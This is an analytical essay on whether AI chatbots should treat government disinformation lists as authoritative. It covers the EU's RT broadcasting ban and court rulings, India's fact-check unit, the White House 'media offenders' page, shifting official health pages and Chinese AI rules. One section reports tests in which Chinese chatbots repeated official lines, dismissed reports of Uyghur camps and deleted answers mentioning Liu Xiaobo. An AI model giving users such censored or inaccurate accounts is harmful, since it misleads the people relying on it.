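The Council said in the preamble that Russia had run a systematic campaign of manipulating media and distorting facts through outlets under the permanent control of its leadership, and that this threatened the EU's public order and security. The ban is meant to last until the war ends and Russia and its outlets stop their propaganda against the EU. The outlets' staff may still do research and interviews in the EU.

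The preamble accuses Russia in general terms of distorting facts, but it does not identify any false claims. The ban covers "any content", so it applies to an accurate RT report of an earthquake as well as a made-up report of a massacre.

RT France, which held a French broadcasting licence, sued a week later. It argued, among other things, that the Council had violated its freedom of expression and given it no hearing. The General Court of the European Union (2022) dismissed the whole case on 27 July 2022. The fast-track procedure took four months and 19 days, according to the court's press summary, *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France’s application* (2022).

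EU law allows a restriction on free expression only if it has a basis in law, leaves the core of the right intact, serves a general interest and is proportionate. The court found that the Council has wide discretion in foreign policy, and that an outlet fully funded by the Russian state could have foreseen sanctions for extensively supporting the invasion. The ban left the core of the right intact because it was temporary and RT France could still broadcast outside the EU. The general interest was to protect the EU's security and press Russia to end the war.

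Most of the evidence concerned proportionality. *RT France v. Council* (Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof, 2022), a commentary by two media-law scholars, goes through it paragraph by paragraph. The court relied on the fact that RT France was owned by a company financed from the Russian state budget and had no rules guaranteeing its editorial independence. It also examined what RT France had published around the start of the war. One article claimed that many jihadist groups had arrived at the front on the Ukrainian side, and a speaker on one programme said the attack was "obviously not an invasion". The court rejected milder measures because it thought banning only certain content would be practically impossible and a warning banner would do little.

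RT France had also argued that its statements were true. The General Court replied that the coverage as a whole had not been balanced, and did not decide whether the statements were true. It could leave that undecided because the ban rested on state control and on support for a war of aggression. An outlet can support a war with accurate statements, for example by reporting only the other side's crimes. The judgment therefore establishes that the EU may ban RT, but not that any given RT story is false.

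The court accepted that the Council had no time to hear RT France before banning it, because officials then expected a short war and television has an immediate effect on the public. It added that a hearing would have made no difference, since nothing RT France said could change the fact that the programmes had gone out. That reasoning is sound for a ban based on what an outlet broadcast, but it would fail for a ruling that a claim was false, because the outlet may have a document that proves the claim true.

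Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof call the judgment "an extremely dangerous precedent". They mainly object that politicians imposed the ban without a prior decision by an independent body. The European Court of Human Rights had upheld Moldova's withdrawal of a broadcaster's licence in 2022, but in that case an independent regulator made the decision and the broadcaster could comment beforehand. The Court had earlier ruled, in *Association Ekin v. France*, against a French law that let a minister ban foreign publications with too few safeguards. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof also point out that EU law does not define "propaganda", and that blocking a whole outlet suppresses a great deal of lawful material.

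The urgency of March 2022 partly justifies the ban, but less so with every year it continues. RT France announced an appeal and closed in early 2023, after the French authorities froze its accounts.

### How the list grew, and whom it binds

The Council had added eleven more media organisations by June 2023, according to *Censorship and Foreign Propaganda in the EU*, a paper from the Dublin think tank IIEA. A list that Science Feedback's fact-checkers compiled from official sources in July 2024 includes the television channel Rossiya 1, the news agency RIA Novosti, the newspapers *Izvestia* and *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, and Voice of Europe, a website that operated from Prague. The Council chose eight more organisations to ban in February 2025, and the ban took effect that April, according to the Irish media regulator's page *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*.

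The procedure became a little slower after the first round. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, the 2022 extension could take effect only after the Council had examined each case and confirmed its decision. That gave outlets a few weeks to object, but their objections went to the Council, which had already adopted the measure.

A separate EU list freezes the assets of people and organisations. DFRLab counted at least 69 sanctioned individuals linked to Russian media in March 2026. Showing content from people or organisations on the list can also break the law, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), because it brings them publicity and possibly income. A developer who wants to obey EU sanctions therefore needs a list of names as well as a list of websites.

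A July 2026 ruling made it much clearer whether an AI company is an "operator". German prosecutors had accused three people of posting videos from RT's German channel on a blog on four occasions in 2023. The blog was free to read and relied on donations, which had totaled about €60,000. A German court asked whether they were operators, since the Commission's guidance applied the word only to commercial or professional activity. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) that the term covers anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, regardless of money or the scale or duration of the activity. The court added that the Commission's guidance is not legally binding, and the Commission rewrote it two weeks later.

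After that ruling, a company whose chatbot reproduces an RT article would struggle to argue that it is not an operator. The Commission's guidance has included search engines since March 2022. It does not mention chatbots, even in the July 2026 version, although ISD had asked for clarification nine months earlier.

*Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, February 2026) urged the Commission to treat ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold for the strictest rules, but it was hard to classify because it writes an answer instead of listing links. At the end of August the Commission classified it as a search engine, the first time it had done so for a chatbot, and gave OpenAI four months to comply (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT,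 Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). That decision concerns the Digital Services Act and not the sanctions, so strictly it doesn't settle whether the sanctions ban applies to ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT is a search engine and the ban covers search engines, OpenAI has little room to argue that ChatGPT is exempt.

National authorities enforce the bans, and they have been slow. EU DisinfoLab reported on 2 December 2026 that France's media regulator, Arcom, had issued formal notices requiring Meta, Telegram and X to block the accounts of sanctioned Russian media and figures. The platforms had ignored Arcom's earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money. The notices came more than four years after the first ban, and they concern social media accounts, which are easier to identify than a quotation inside a chatbot's answer.

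### Withholding an outlet without judging its claims

The Commission says that journalists may use extracts from banned outlets objectively, to illustrate what those outlets are telling people. Nobody has ruled on whether a chatbot may do the same. The full press reviews that Reporters Without Borders obtained from chatbots would be hard to defend, since they did little but relay RT's work. Reporting an RT claim alongside the evidence against it looks much closer to what the Commission allows. Developers should not rely too heavily on this exception, though, because it appears in the Commission's guidance, which does not bind the courts, and not in the article that imposes the ban. A judge would have to derive it from the right to freedom of expression.

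Even on the strictest reading, the EU's ban on RT limits what a developer can show but doesn't require the developer to call any claim false. For example, a 2024 RT article about Ukrainians drowning in the Tisza river gave the correct number of deaths. A chatbot in the EU may have to leave out the link and RT's wording, but it can give the same number from another source. If it told the user that the number was Russian disinformation, it would be making a false statement that no law required.

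A chatbot that refuses to show RT's articles because of EU sanctions should give the sanctions as its reason. That explanation is true if the company has read the law correctly. Calling an RT report disinformation is a claim about the report itself, and it needs evidence about the report. A developer who used the sanctions annex to label training articles as false would be making that claim thousands of times without such evidence.

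Other governments go further than the EU. Singapore's correction orders require a platform to display a minister's verdict, but not to agree with it. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid the services to produce "false and harmful" information, and state bodies decide what that covers, so a Chinese company has a legal duty to follow its government on what is false. That duty explains why its chatbot denies or avoids the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it isn't evidence about whether the massacre happened.

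### The case for letting a government decide

The best argument for giving a government the last word applies only to democracies, and it goes roughly like this:

1. An elected government answers to voters, while an AI company answers to its owners.
2. Governments have intelligence about foreign operations that nobody else has.
3. Somebody has to judge, because a chatbot can't answer a question about a disputed claim without relying on someone's view of it.
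4. So a chatbot should treat an elected government's verdict as final.

Elected governments are accountable to voters, and that matters a great deal for questions of policy. Voters can decide whether they want RT on their televisions or public money spent on a counter-disinformation unit. But elections don't select people for their knowledge of particular facts. In 1897 the lower house of the Indiana legislature unanimously passed a bill that implied a wrong value for pi, though its members were as accountable as any other legislators. The state senate shelved the bill after a visiting mathematics professor explained the problem.

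Voters also struggle to hold anyone accountable for individual entries. Hardly any of them will notice one bad entry among 19,500, though they would notice a tax rise. National leaders, rather than voters directly, choose the head of the EU's diplomatic service, and according to a notice on EUvsDisinfo's website, its publications are not an official EU position, so no politician takes responsibility for a given entry. When the Dutch parliament objected, the database continued because the other governments wanted to keep it. This is normal in a union of 27 countries, but it shows how little control voters in any one country have.

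The second premise has some impressive support. In the weeks before February 2022, American and British officials said publicly, based on secret intelligence, that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Many European officials and analysts doubted it, and they were wrong. But in February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His main source was an informant codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up, and no such laboratories existed. In both cases, outsiders heard confident claims from officials and could not examine the evidence.

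Undisclosed intelligence is a reason to take a government's claim seriously, especially if the government has been right about similar things, but it can't settle a question for people who have no way to check it. It is also less relevant to existing lists, which mostly rely on public material. EUvsDisinfo works from media reports, VIGINUM studies what anyone can see online, and the Council's evidence against RT France consisted of programmes and articles that RT France had published. Relying on public evidence is to their credit, but it also means that a chatbot can weigh the evidence, so the government's authority adds little.

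The third premise is the hardest to answer. If a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't defer to a government, the developer decides instead. AI companies have their own interests, such as keeping access to large markets, and it is reasonable to worry about unelected executives deciding what hundreds of millions of people read about a war.

Government lists don't remove that worry, because the list-maker is often a party to the dispute. About half of EUvsDisinfo's entries concern the war in Ukraine, in which the EU backs Ukraine, and the team behind the database also has the job of promoting EU policy. In 2017 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* criticised it for relying only on Ukrainian sources in its account of fighting at Avdiivka. The account may have been right, but a court would not let one side's press office write the verdict, even if that office was usually truthful. Russia's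 Foreign Ministry has a much weaker claim to be impartial about reporting on Russia.

The need for judgement also doesn't mean that one body's judgement must be final. Historians, newspapers and scientific academies regularly judge disputed claims, and nobody has to adopt their conclusions. During the Dutch dispute, the media-law professor Wouter Hins accepted that EUvsDisinfo had made a mistake, but called the idea that the government should therefore keep quiet "rather unworldly". He is right, because a state that knows a document is forged should say so, and its citizens would be worse off if it didn't. His argument supports letting a government publish its verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict should be final.

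A government can settle some questions because its decision creates the fact. RT is under EU sanctions because the Council imposed them, and a chatbot would be wrong to consult other opinions on whether RT is sanctioned. The same goes for whether a law is in force or who holds a country's ambassadorial posts. But a government cannot settle in this way whether a missile came from Russia, or whether an article about the missile was fair.

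### India's fact-check unit

India tried to give legal force to government decisions about what is false. In April 2023 the central government amended its rules to require online platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host anything about the government's own business that an official fact-check unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that ignored the unit risked losing its legal immunity for what users post. It was formally free to keep a flagged post, but it would then have to defend the post in court, and few companies would take that risk for a user's comment about a ministry.

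Kunal Kamra, a political comedian, challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, as did the Editors Guild of India and associations of magazines and broadcasters. Two judges disagreed in January 2024, so the case went to a third, A. S. Chandurkar. In March, while he was still considering it, the government named the Press Information Bureau's unit as the official fact-checker, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment the next day. Chandurkar found against the rule in September, and the court struck it down.

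Chandurkar held that the rule violated the constitutional rights to equality and free speech and went beyond the law it was supposed to implement. The rule did not define "fake", "false" or "misleading", so platforms could not know what the words covered and would remove too much. The state had no duty to make sure that citizens received only information that its unit had approved. The government also could not explain why a statement about its business needed this treatment online when the same statement in a printed newspaper did not. G. S. Patel, the other judge in the majority, stressed that the rule made the government a judge in its own cause.

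The dissenting judge, Neela Gokhale, made a serious argument that the government was best placed to know the facts about its own business, that platforms could add a disclaimer instead of deleting a post, and that anyone unhappy with the result could still go to court. The government often does know such facts best, for instance whether a subsidy exists. But "misleading" covers much more than that, including whether a critic has given a fair impression of how the subsidy works, and the government is the worst-placed judge of that question.

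Under the judgment, the unit can still publish its ratings and platforms can ignore them, unless the Supreme Court decides otherwise. A developer who used the ratings as ground truth would voluntarily give them the kind of force that the court refused to let the government impose.

### The 2017 declaration on "fake news"

The fullest international statement on the subject is a joint declaration issued in March 2017 by the officials responsible for freedom of expression at the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States (OAS) and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The declaration has no legal force, but it summarises how these bodies interpret binding treaties.

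The declaration affirms that the right to impart information is not limited to "correct" statements. It also states that general bans on spreading information based on vague ideas, such as "false news" or "non-objective information", are incompatible with international standards and should be abolished. The task force's criterion, a "partial, distorted, or false" picture, would plainly be too vague under this standard if it were used as a legal ban. EUvsDisinfo doesn't ban anything, so the declaration gives no reason to close it.

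Under the declaration, blocking whole websites is an extreme measure. A state may stop the rebroadcasting of a foreign station only if a court or another independent and impartial body has found that the station seriously and persistently broke a legitimate content rule, and if other remedies have failed. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof conclude that the RT ban does not meet this standard because a council of ministers imposed it. The EU's defenders can reply that the standard was written for ordinary broadcasting disputes, not for the first week of a war.

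Under the declaration, government officials also should not make or spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false, and they should take care that what they publish is reliable. A disinformation list is a government publication, so a careless entry breaches the standard the list is meant to enforce. The declaration recommends that platforms set clear rules in advance, base them on objective reasons, and let users contest decisions. An AI company that adopted a government's list wholesale would struggle to meet that recommendation, because it could not explain the reasons for entries it had never examined.

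### Which safeguards would strengthen a list's claim?

No procedure can give a government the power to make a claim false, but some procedures make its verdicts better evidence, especially published criteria, notice to the people or outlets named, a way to appeal, and review by someone independent of the issuer.

Published criteria let a developer work out what a label means. Without the disclaimer on EUvsDisinfo's website, for example, nobody could tell that a listed claim may be partial rather than false. Notifying targets makes a list's record of corrections informative, because a small number of retractions means little if most targets don't know they are listed. Notification has little value for anonymous sites like those in the Pravda network, where there may be nobody to write to.

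An appeal's value as evidence of whether a statement is true depends on the question the court decides. RT France's appeal went before about fifteen judges, but its outcome is not evidence of whether RT's reporting was true. In Singapore, someone who receives a correction order can appeal to the High Court on the ground that the statement was true. If the court hears that appeal fairly and rejects it, the rejection is evidence that the statement was false.

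| List | Published criteria | Notice to those named | Way to contest | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUvsDisinfo | Yes, a short notice on the site | Not routinely, as of 2018 | Form for reporting mistakes | None built in |
| EU broadcasting ban | Reasons in the regulation, but "propaganda" is undefined | None before the first ban | Lawsuit in the EU's General Court | Yes, by judges, once the ban is adopted |
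| France: VIGINUM | Yes, in a 2021 decree | None required | No special procedure | An ethics and scientific committee oversees the agency |
| Singapore: correction orders | Yes, in the 2019 law | Yes, the order itself | Minister first, then the High Court | Yes, by judges, who can consider whether the statement is true |
| Ukraine: 2022 list of speakers | Only two months after publication | None known | None known | None known |
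| Russia: Foreign Ministry | None | None known | None known | None known |

Singapore's scheme looks best on paper, but it is also the one critics most often accuse of silencing the opposition. Ministers there decide which false statements warrant an order, and a fair appeal against each order can't correct a one-sided choice of targets. Independent reviewers therefore need to examine how the issuer chooses its targets as well as the individual entries. VIGINUM's committee could review those choices because it follows the agency's work as a whole.

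EUvsDisinfo has no built-in independent review and, as of 2018, did not routinely notify the outlets it listed, probably because its makers never meant an entry to have consequences. The Dutch publishers withdrew their lawsuit in March 2018 after getting their correction, so no court ruled on whether the EU owed them a hearing. Adding the missing safeguards would take little effort. The task force could email outlets when it lists their articles, publish a log of changed or withdrawn entries, and let an outside panel decide contested cases.

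The Netherlands may soon face these choices. According to EU DisinfoLab, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has set out how the country could build a government unit to counter foreign manipulation, modelled on those in France, Lithuania and Sweden. If that unit is to publish a list, the Dutch parliament can write notice, appeal and outside review into the unit's founding rules before the first entry appears.

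## Can a system be neutral if it follows one government's list?

People use "neutral" to mean at least three things. Equal treatment means applying one rule to every source, so a system that discounts unsupported claims from Moscow also discounts them from Kyiv, Washington and Brussels. Balance means giving the sides of a dispute similar space and weight. Accuracy means reporting what the evidence supports, even if it repeatedly favors the same side. A system that follows one government's list may be accurate about the claims on the list, but it does not give equal treatment unless that government examines its own side's claims just as closely.

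### When the three conflict

After Russian troops left Bucha, a town near Kyiv, at the end of March 2022, reporters found dead civilians in the streets. Ukraine accused the Russian army of killing them. Russia's defence ministry replied that Ukraine had staged the scene after the troops left. Satellite images from mid-March, when Russian troops still held the town, showed bodies on one of the streets. A chatbot that gave both accounts without saying that the Russian one is false would be balanced but inaccurate.

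Checking every government's account against physical evidence treats both sides alike and leads to the accurate answer. Refusing to believe any government about a war it is fighting also treats both sides alike, but it would mean rejecting Ukraine's account, which was right.

A chatbot that gives equal weight to a true claim and a false one misstates the evidence. If the evidence makes a claim 99% likely, presenting the question as open suggests something closer to 50%. This error always favours whoever made the false claim. It also gives governments a reason to lie, since a denial is easy and is enough to create a second side. When the dispute is over numbers, it rewards exaggeration. If one government truthfully reports 400 deaths and its enemy reports none, a chatbot that splits the difference will say 200. The truthful government would have had to claim 800 for the chatbot to give the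 correct figure.

A chatbot should aim for balance when the evidence is divided or when people disagree about values, as they do over whether Ukraine should accept a ceasefire that leaves Russia in control of occupied land. A list that mixes opinions with falsehoods, as EUvsDisinfo sometimes does, can make a chatbot one-sided on the questions where balance matters most.

### What a one-sided list leaves out

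A list can be right in every entry and still skew a system because it covers only one adversary's false claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries at war each make 1,000 claims. Country A makes 300 false ones and country B makes 100. A list covers only A and contains 120 of its false claims and no true ones. A chatbot that takes its verdicts from the list will call 120 of A's claims false and none of B's. A made three times as many false claims as B, but the chatbot would find none by B, and an audit of the list's entries wouldn't reveal the problem.

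On 24 February 2022, the first day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Russian warship attacked Snake Island in the Black Sea. President Zelenskyy announced that all 13 Ukrainian border guards there had died heroically, while Russia said it had taken the defenders prisoner. A few days later, the Ukrainian navy confirmed that they were alive in Russian captivity. Zelenskyy may well have believed his false claim, but EUvsDisinfo does not record false claims from Kyiv.

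A small team has good reason to specialise, and the skew appears only when a developer uses the list as a general guide to what is false. Adding similar lists doesn't help much, since the EU, France and Ukraine mostly watch the same adversary.

A one-sided list does more harm in a test than in a chatbot. People choose what to ask a chatbot, so the harm comes mostly when they ask about claims from the side the list omits and get no warning. CAISI's evaluation of Chinese models tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so a model that repeated every U.S. government falsehood could have scored perfectly.

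### The same rule for every government

A developer can test whether a rule is consistent by writing it without naming any country and checking everything it admits. "Trust government lists" admits EUvsDisinfo, but also the Russian Foreign Ministry's page of Western articles stamped "fake" and the Chinese platform that refutes rumours. Chinese officials have a poor record of using the word "rumour". On 1 January 2020, police in Wuhan announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about a new pneumonia, which turned out to be Covid-19.

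The rule also lets in an American list. The White House published the web page *Media Offenders* (2025) on 28 November and describes it as a tracker that "fact checks and holds Fake News accountable". An entry names the outlet and the reporters, assigns categories such as "bias", "malpractice", "omission of context" or "lie", and sets out "the offense", "the truth" and some links. This format is closer to EUvsDisinfo's than to the Russian ministry's red stamp.

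Many entries criticize coverage without disputing a fact. On one page of six, the White House complains that NBC News quoted too few Republicans, that a *New York Times* reporter asked for comment at 2:28 on Easter morning and published about an hour later, and that the *Los Angeles Times* left out a murder suspect's immigration status. It also faults CBS News for describing a deported man with 27 arrests as a "Colorado grandfather". These may be fair criticisms of journalism, but a chatbot couldn't use them to determine what is true.

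Only one of the six is categorized as a "lie". It concerns a CNN report that an early American intelligence assessment suggested the strikes on Iran had not destroyed its nuclear sites. The White House calls the assessment inaccurate and confidential, and so concedes that it existed. CNN's headline attributed the view to the assessment, so the headline could be accurate even if the assessment was wrong. The EU's task force made the same kind of mistake when it listed *De Gelderlander* for reporting what a Russian missile company had said.

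The launch arose from a dispute over what Donald Trump had meant. Democratic lawmakers had recorded a video reminding service members that they need not follow unlawful orders, and Trump called this "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH". The White House listed the *Boston Globe*, CBS News and the *Independent* for reporting that he had called for the lawmakers' execution, when in its view he wanted them held accountable. It also accused the media of implying that he had given illegal orders. The Associated Press found in *Another Line of Attack* that the cited articles did not say whether he had given such orders.

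The Associated Press counted 23 outlets on the White House list, none of which appeals to conservatives. The *Washington Post* had the most stories listed, with six. Fox News appeared briefly because, according to The Independent's *White House drops Fox News from its ‘media offenders’ Hall of Shame*, the White House had mistakenly attributed another reporter's questions to the network. It removed the entry when Fox objected. The White House kept a *Post* story about the Coast Guard no longer classing swastikas as hate symbols, although the Coast Guard had reversed that change after the story ran, which suggests the reporting was right.

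Press freedom groups condemned the page. The Committee to Protect Journalists said it created a "dangerous permission structure" for attacks on reporters and noted that the first update named four of them (CPJ, 2025). The Society of Professional Journalists wrote to the White House about the risk of harassment (Phoenix SPJ, *SPJ urges White House to take down ‘media offenders’ webpage*, 2025). Reporters Without Borders objected that the page gave no factual breakdown of what was wrong with the reporting (*New White House “Hall of Shame” Webpage Expands Trump’s War*, 2025). That is true of some entries, but others give reasons and links.

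Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, defended the list as a way to hold journalists accountable. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that has accused the press of liberal bias since 1987, welcomed it, and an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) argued that Republicans had endured one-sided coverage for decades. The coverage as a whole may have been one-sided, but an outlet can lean left even if none of its listed articles is false.

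A developer who accepts EUvsDisinfo and rejects the White House list can't defend the choice by saying that governments are reliable. They would need to point to a difference between the lists that they would count for or against any list, whoever made it. One such difference is that the White House judges reporting about itself, while the EU team mostly judges stories by another state's media. Another is that the EU team more often disputes facts. But these are differences of degree, since EUvsDisinfo also lists opinions and its makers also promote EU policy.

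### Democracies with a free press

A narrower rule would trust only lists from democracies with a free press. The best argument for it is that people in such countries can find a list's mistakes and safely complain about them. Dutch journalists found errors in EUvsDisinfo, the Dutch parliament took up the case, and the EU retracted the entries. Nobody can do the same to the Russian ministry from inside Russia. Courts help too, as when the Bombay High Court struck down India's fact-check rule.

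The United States had elections, independent courts and strong legal protection for the press in November 2025, and its government still published a list of media offenders. A free press makes it more likely that somebody will expose a bad list, but it doesn't stop the government from making one or force it to withdraw one.

The rule also requires a yes-or-no answer for countries that are somewhere in between. On 18 September 2026 Trump announced that he was banning three news organisations from the White House (Datoc and Lim, *Trump bans CNN, MS Now, and Politico from White House*, 2026). On 13 October a federal judge, Timothy Kelly, blocked the ban as a likely violation of the First and Fifth Amendments (CBS News, *Judge blocks Trump's White House ban targeting CNN, MS NOW and Politico*, 2026). A developer who had to classify the United States that month could have defended either answer,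 citing the ban against the country or the ruling in its favour.

Classifications can also change quickly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) classifies state-run media using State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. The paper applies the 2025 ratings to every year, including years when the agency was rated independent. As a result, 58% of the English-language pages from American state media in its collection count as state-controlled, compared with none under the 2024 ratings.

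Someone also has to decide which countries have a free press. The obvious tool is the Reporters Without Borders index, which ranked India, the world's largest democracy, 151st of 180 countries in 2025. But the organisation had publicly demanded that the White House take down its list. That demand may have been right, but a developer using the index would be replacing one body's judgement with the judgement of another that had already taken a side.

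Relying on the press to correct a list has a subtler problem. Journalists in a democracy have a strong incentive to defend themselves or each other, but much less to defend an accurate report from a hostile state, so a free press checks a list least where the government is most likely to be careless. The rule is a sensible reason to start with more confidence in a French list than a Russian one, but not to treat the French list as always right.

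### When the official page changes

Even an honest institution with no adversary to counter changes its position. In three public health cases, an AI system tied to the official position would have changed its answer on the day the institution changed its wording, whether or not the evidence had changed.

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". It said the virus spread mainly in droplets that fall quickly to the ground. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO changed its guidance in stages, acknowledged in April 2021 that the virus could travel in the air beyond conversational distance, and used the word "airborne" on its website that December. A chatbot that followed the WHO's position would have told a user in April 2020 that airborne spread was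 a myth, and might have had little reason to recommend opening a window. By 2022 it would have recommended ventilation, though the virus had spread through the air all along. The WHO's doubts in March 2020 were defensible, but it should not have presented its position as fact.

In February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies, Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped on 26 May 2021, the day President Biden announced that he had asked intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin further. Strictly, the rule covered claims that the virus was engineered, not claims that a natural virus had accidentally escaped from a laboratory, though the two are easy to confuse. A system that followed the rule would have labeled the claim that the virus was man-made false in April and open to investigation in June.

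The official American position has since moved much further, and the White House website now has a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". A chatbot that relied on that site would today present as settled a claim that Facebook was deleting in early 2021. The evidence does not settle the question either way. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence pointed towards a spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not supplied.

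Authorities also repeat one another's early statements. According to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, Chinese authorities reported in early 2020 that there was no clear evidence of the virus passing between people, and international health organisations amplified this claim. A system that trusted only those organisations would still have repeated the mistake.

In the last case, a government agency replaced a correct claim with a wrong one. For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that research showed no link between vaccines and autism, citing its own 2013 study among other evidence (HealthDay (2025)). On 19 November 2025 the agency replaced the page. According to Good Morning America, which quoted the new text, the agency called its old message "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research had never ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines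 cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

No new discovery prompted the CDC to revise its page on autism and vaccines. NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, as evidence against a link. FactCheck.org, a project at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* that the revised page, not the earlier one, was misleading. The page's reasoning is also faulty, because no study can rule out an effect of every possible size. By the same standard, nobody could say that carrots don't cause autism. The change followed the views of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Seitz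 and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026) reports that his own research had not produced evidence of a link by August 2026.

A chatbot tied to the CDC's page would have told a parent on 18 November that vaccines don't cause autism, and two days later that the statement lacked evidence. It might have said both at once, because the CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk explaining that it had agreed to do so with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. The agency changed the page again in July 2026. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement*, reported that Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee to run the agency, although the page still described the old claim as not evidence-based. A WHO expert committee had reaffirmed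 in December 2025 that vaccines don't cause autism, so a rule of trusting official health bodies would have given contradictory answers.

Official health pages are right about most things, and someone who ignored them all would do far worse. But a revision can correct an error or introduce one, and a system that only copies the current page can't distinguish the two.

### China, where the state sets the answers

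China has gone furthest in tying AI systems to official positions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the country's AI rules as an extension of its broader internet controls, which require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. The 2023 interim measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could incite subversion or harm the country's image.

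In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document on how companies should comply. Developers must sample each source of training text before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering a list of risks, the first of which is violating socialist values, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must pass. The state's definitions therefore restrict both the model's training text and its answers.

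In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, Reporters Without Borders describes testing DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. Its researchers set their accounts' location to New York and asked more than 100 questions on about 30 topics, mainly in Chinese. None of the chatbots gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it began to write an answer, then deleted all of it as Liu's name started to appear.

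On other subjects the chatbots gave the official line. All three repeated the Party's description of China as a "whole-process people's democracy". Qwen dismissed reports of camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang as "baseless speculation", and Ernie called them rumours from hostile forces. In July 2025, during a scandal over food that had given hundreds of children lead poisoning, DeepSeek said the government was prioritising people's health and had taken steps to investigate.

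These systems are inaccurate, and they treat governments unequally by exempting one from scrutiny. A Chinese official could still call them consistent, since they apply the state's rules without exception. The test also found almost no difference between answers in Chinese, English, French and Japanese. That points to deliberate control, because a model that had just absorbed its views from Chinese text would probably lean less towards Beijing in French. But the GLM-5.3 Flash answer that Ozerov recorded for Vals AI, on human rights violations, shows that the control isn't complete.

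### The American rule on "ideological neutrality"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful, to put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies remain free to sell other models to the public.

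The order responded to a real failure in early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images, including people of colour in Nazi uniforms, and Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. The order is also milder than its title suggests. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgements, for example by sharing its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 likewise relied mainly on documents and on a way for users to report bad answers.

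Critics nevertheless saw the order as pressure on speech. Senator Edward Markey urged AI companies to resist, arguing that it gave them a financial reason to avoid answers that would upset the administration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the order would push companies to censor their models and abandon work on reducing bias. A vendor that breaks the terms can also have to pay for shutting down its system, which gives it a reason to be cautious about borderline answers.

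The order's wording fails the consistency test in one respect. The principle is general, but its only example of a dogma comes from the administration's opponents, and the preamble likewise lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official applying the order would have clear guidance on only one side's ideology.

The two principles could also conflict with the government's own publications. Since November 2025, a truthful model has had to contradict the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. The order doesn't tell agencies to judge a model's answers against official pages or the White House list, and "truth-seeking" gives a vendor a good argument for the accurate answer. But the government that wrote the page is also the customer, and a company that wants to keep its contract might prefer a vague answer.

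### Why leaving out the lists isn't neutral either

The main objection to a developer ignoring government lists altogether is that governments influence models anyway, through what they publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper that NPR reported on, makes the best case for this. It presents six linked studies, most of them about China.

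Researchers started with two collections of Chinese text that the state had coordinated: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, they found 3.1 million documents (1.64%) that shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

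Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, and the rest had spread to other parts of the web. A developer who blocked every Chinese government and news site would have kept nearly 90% of them, and using a foreign government's list of outlets would probably have removed no more.

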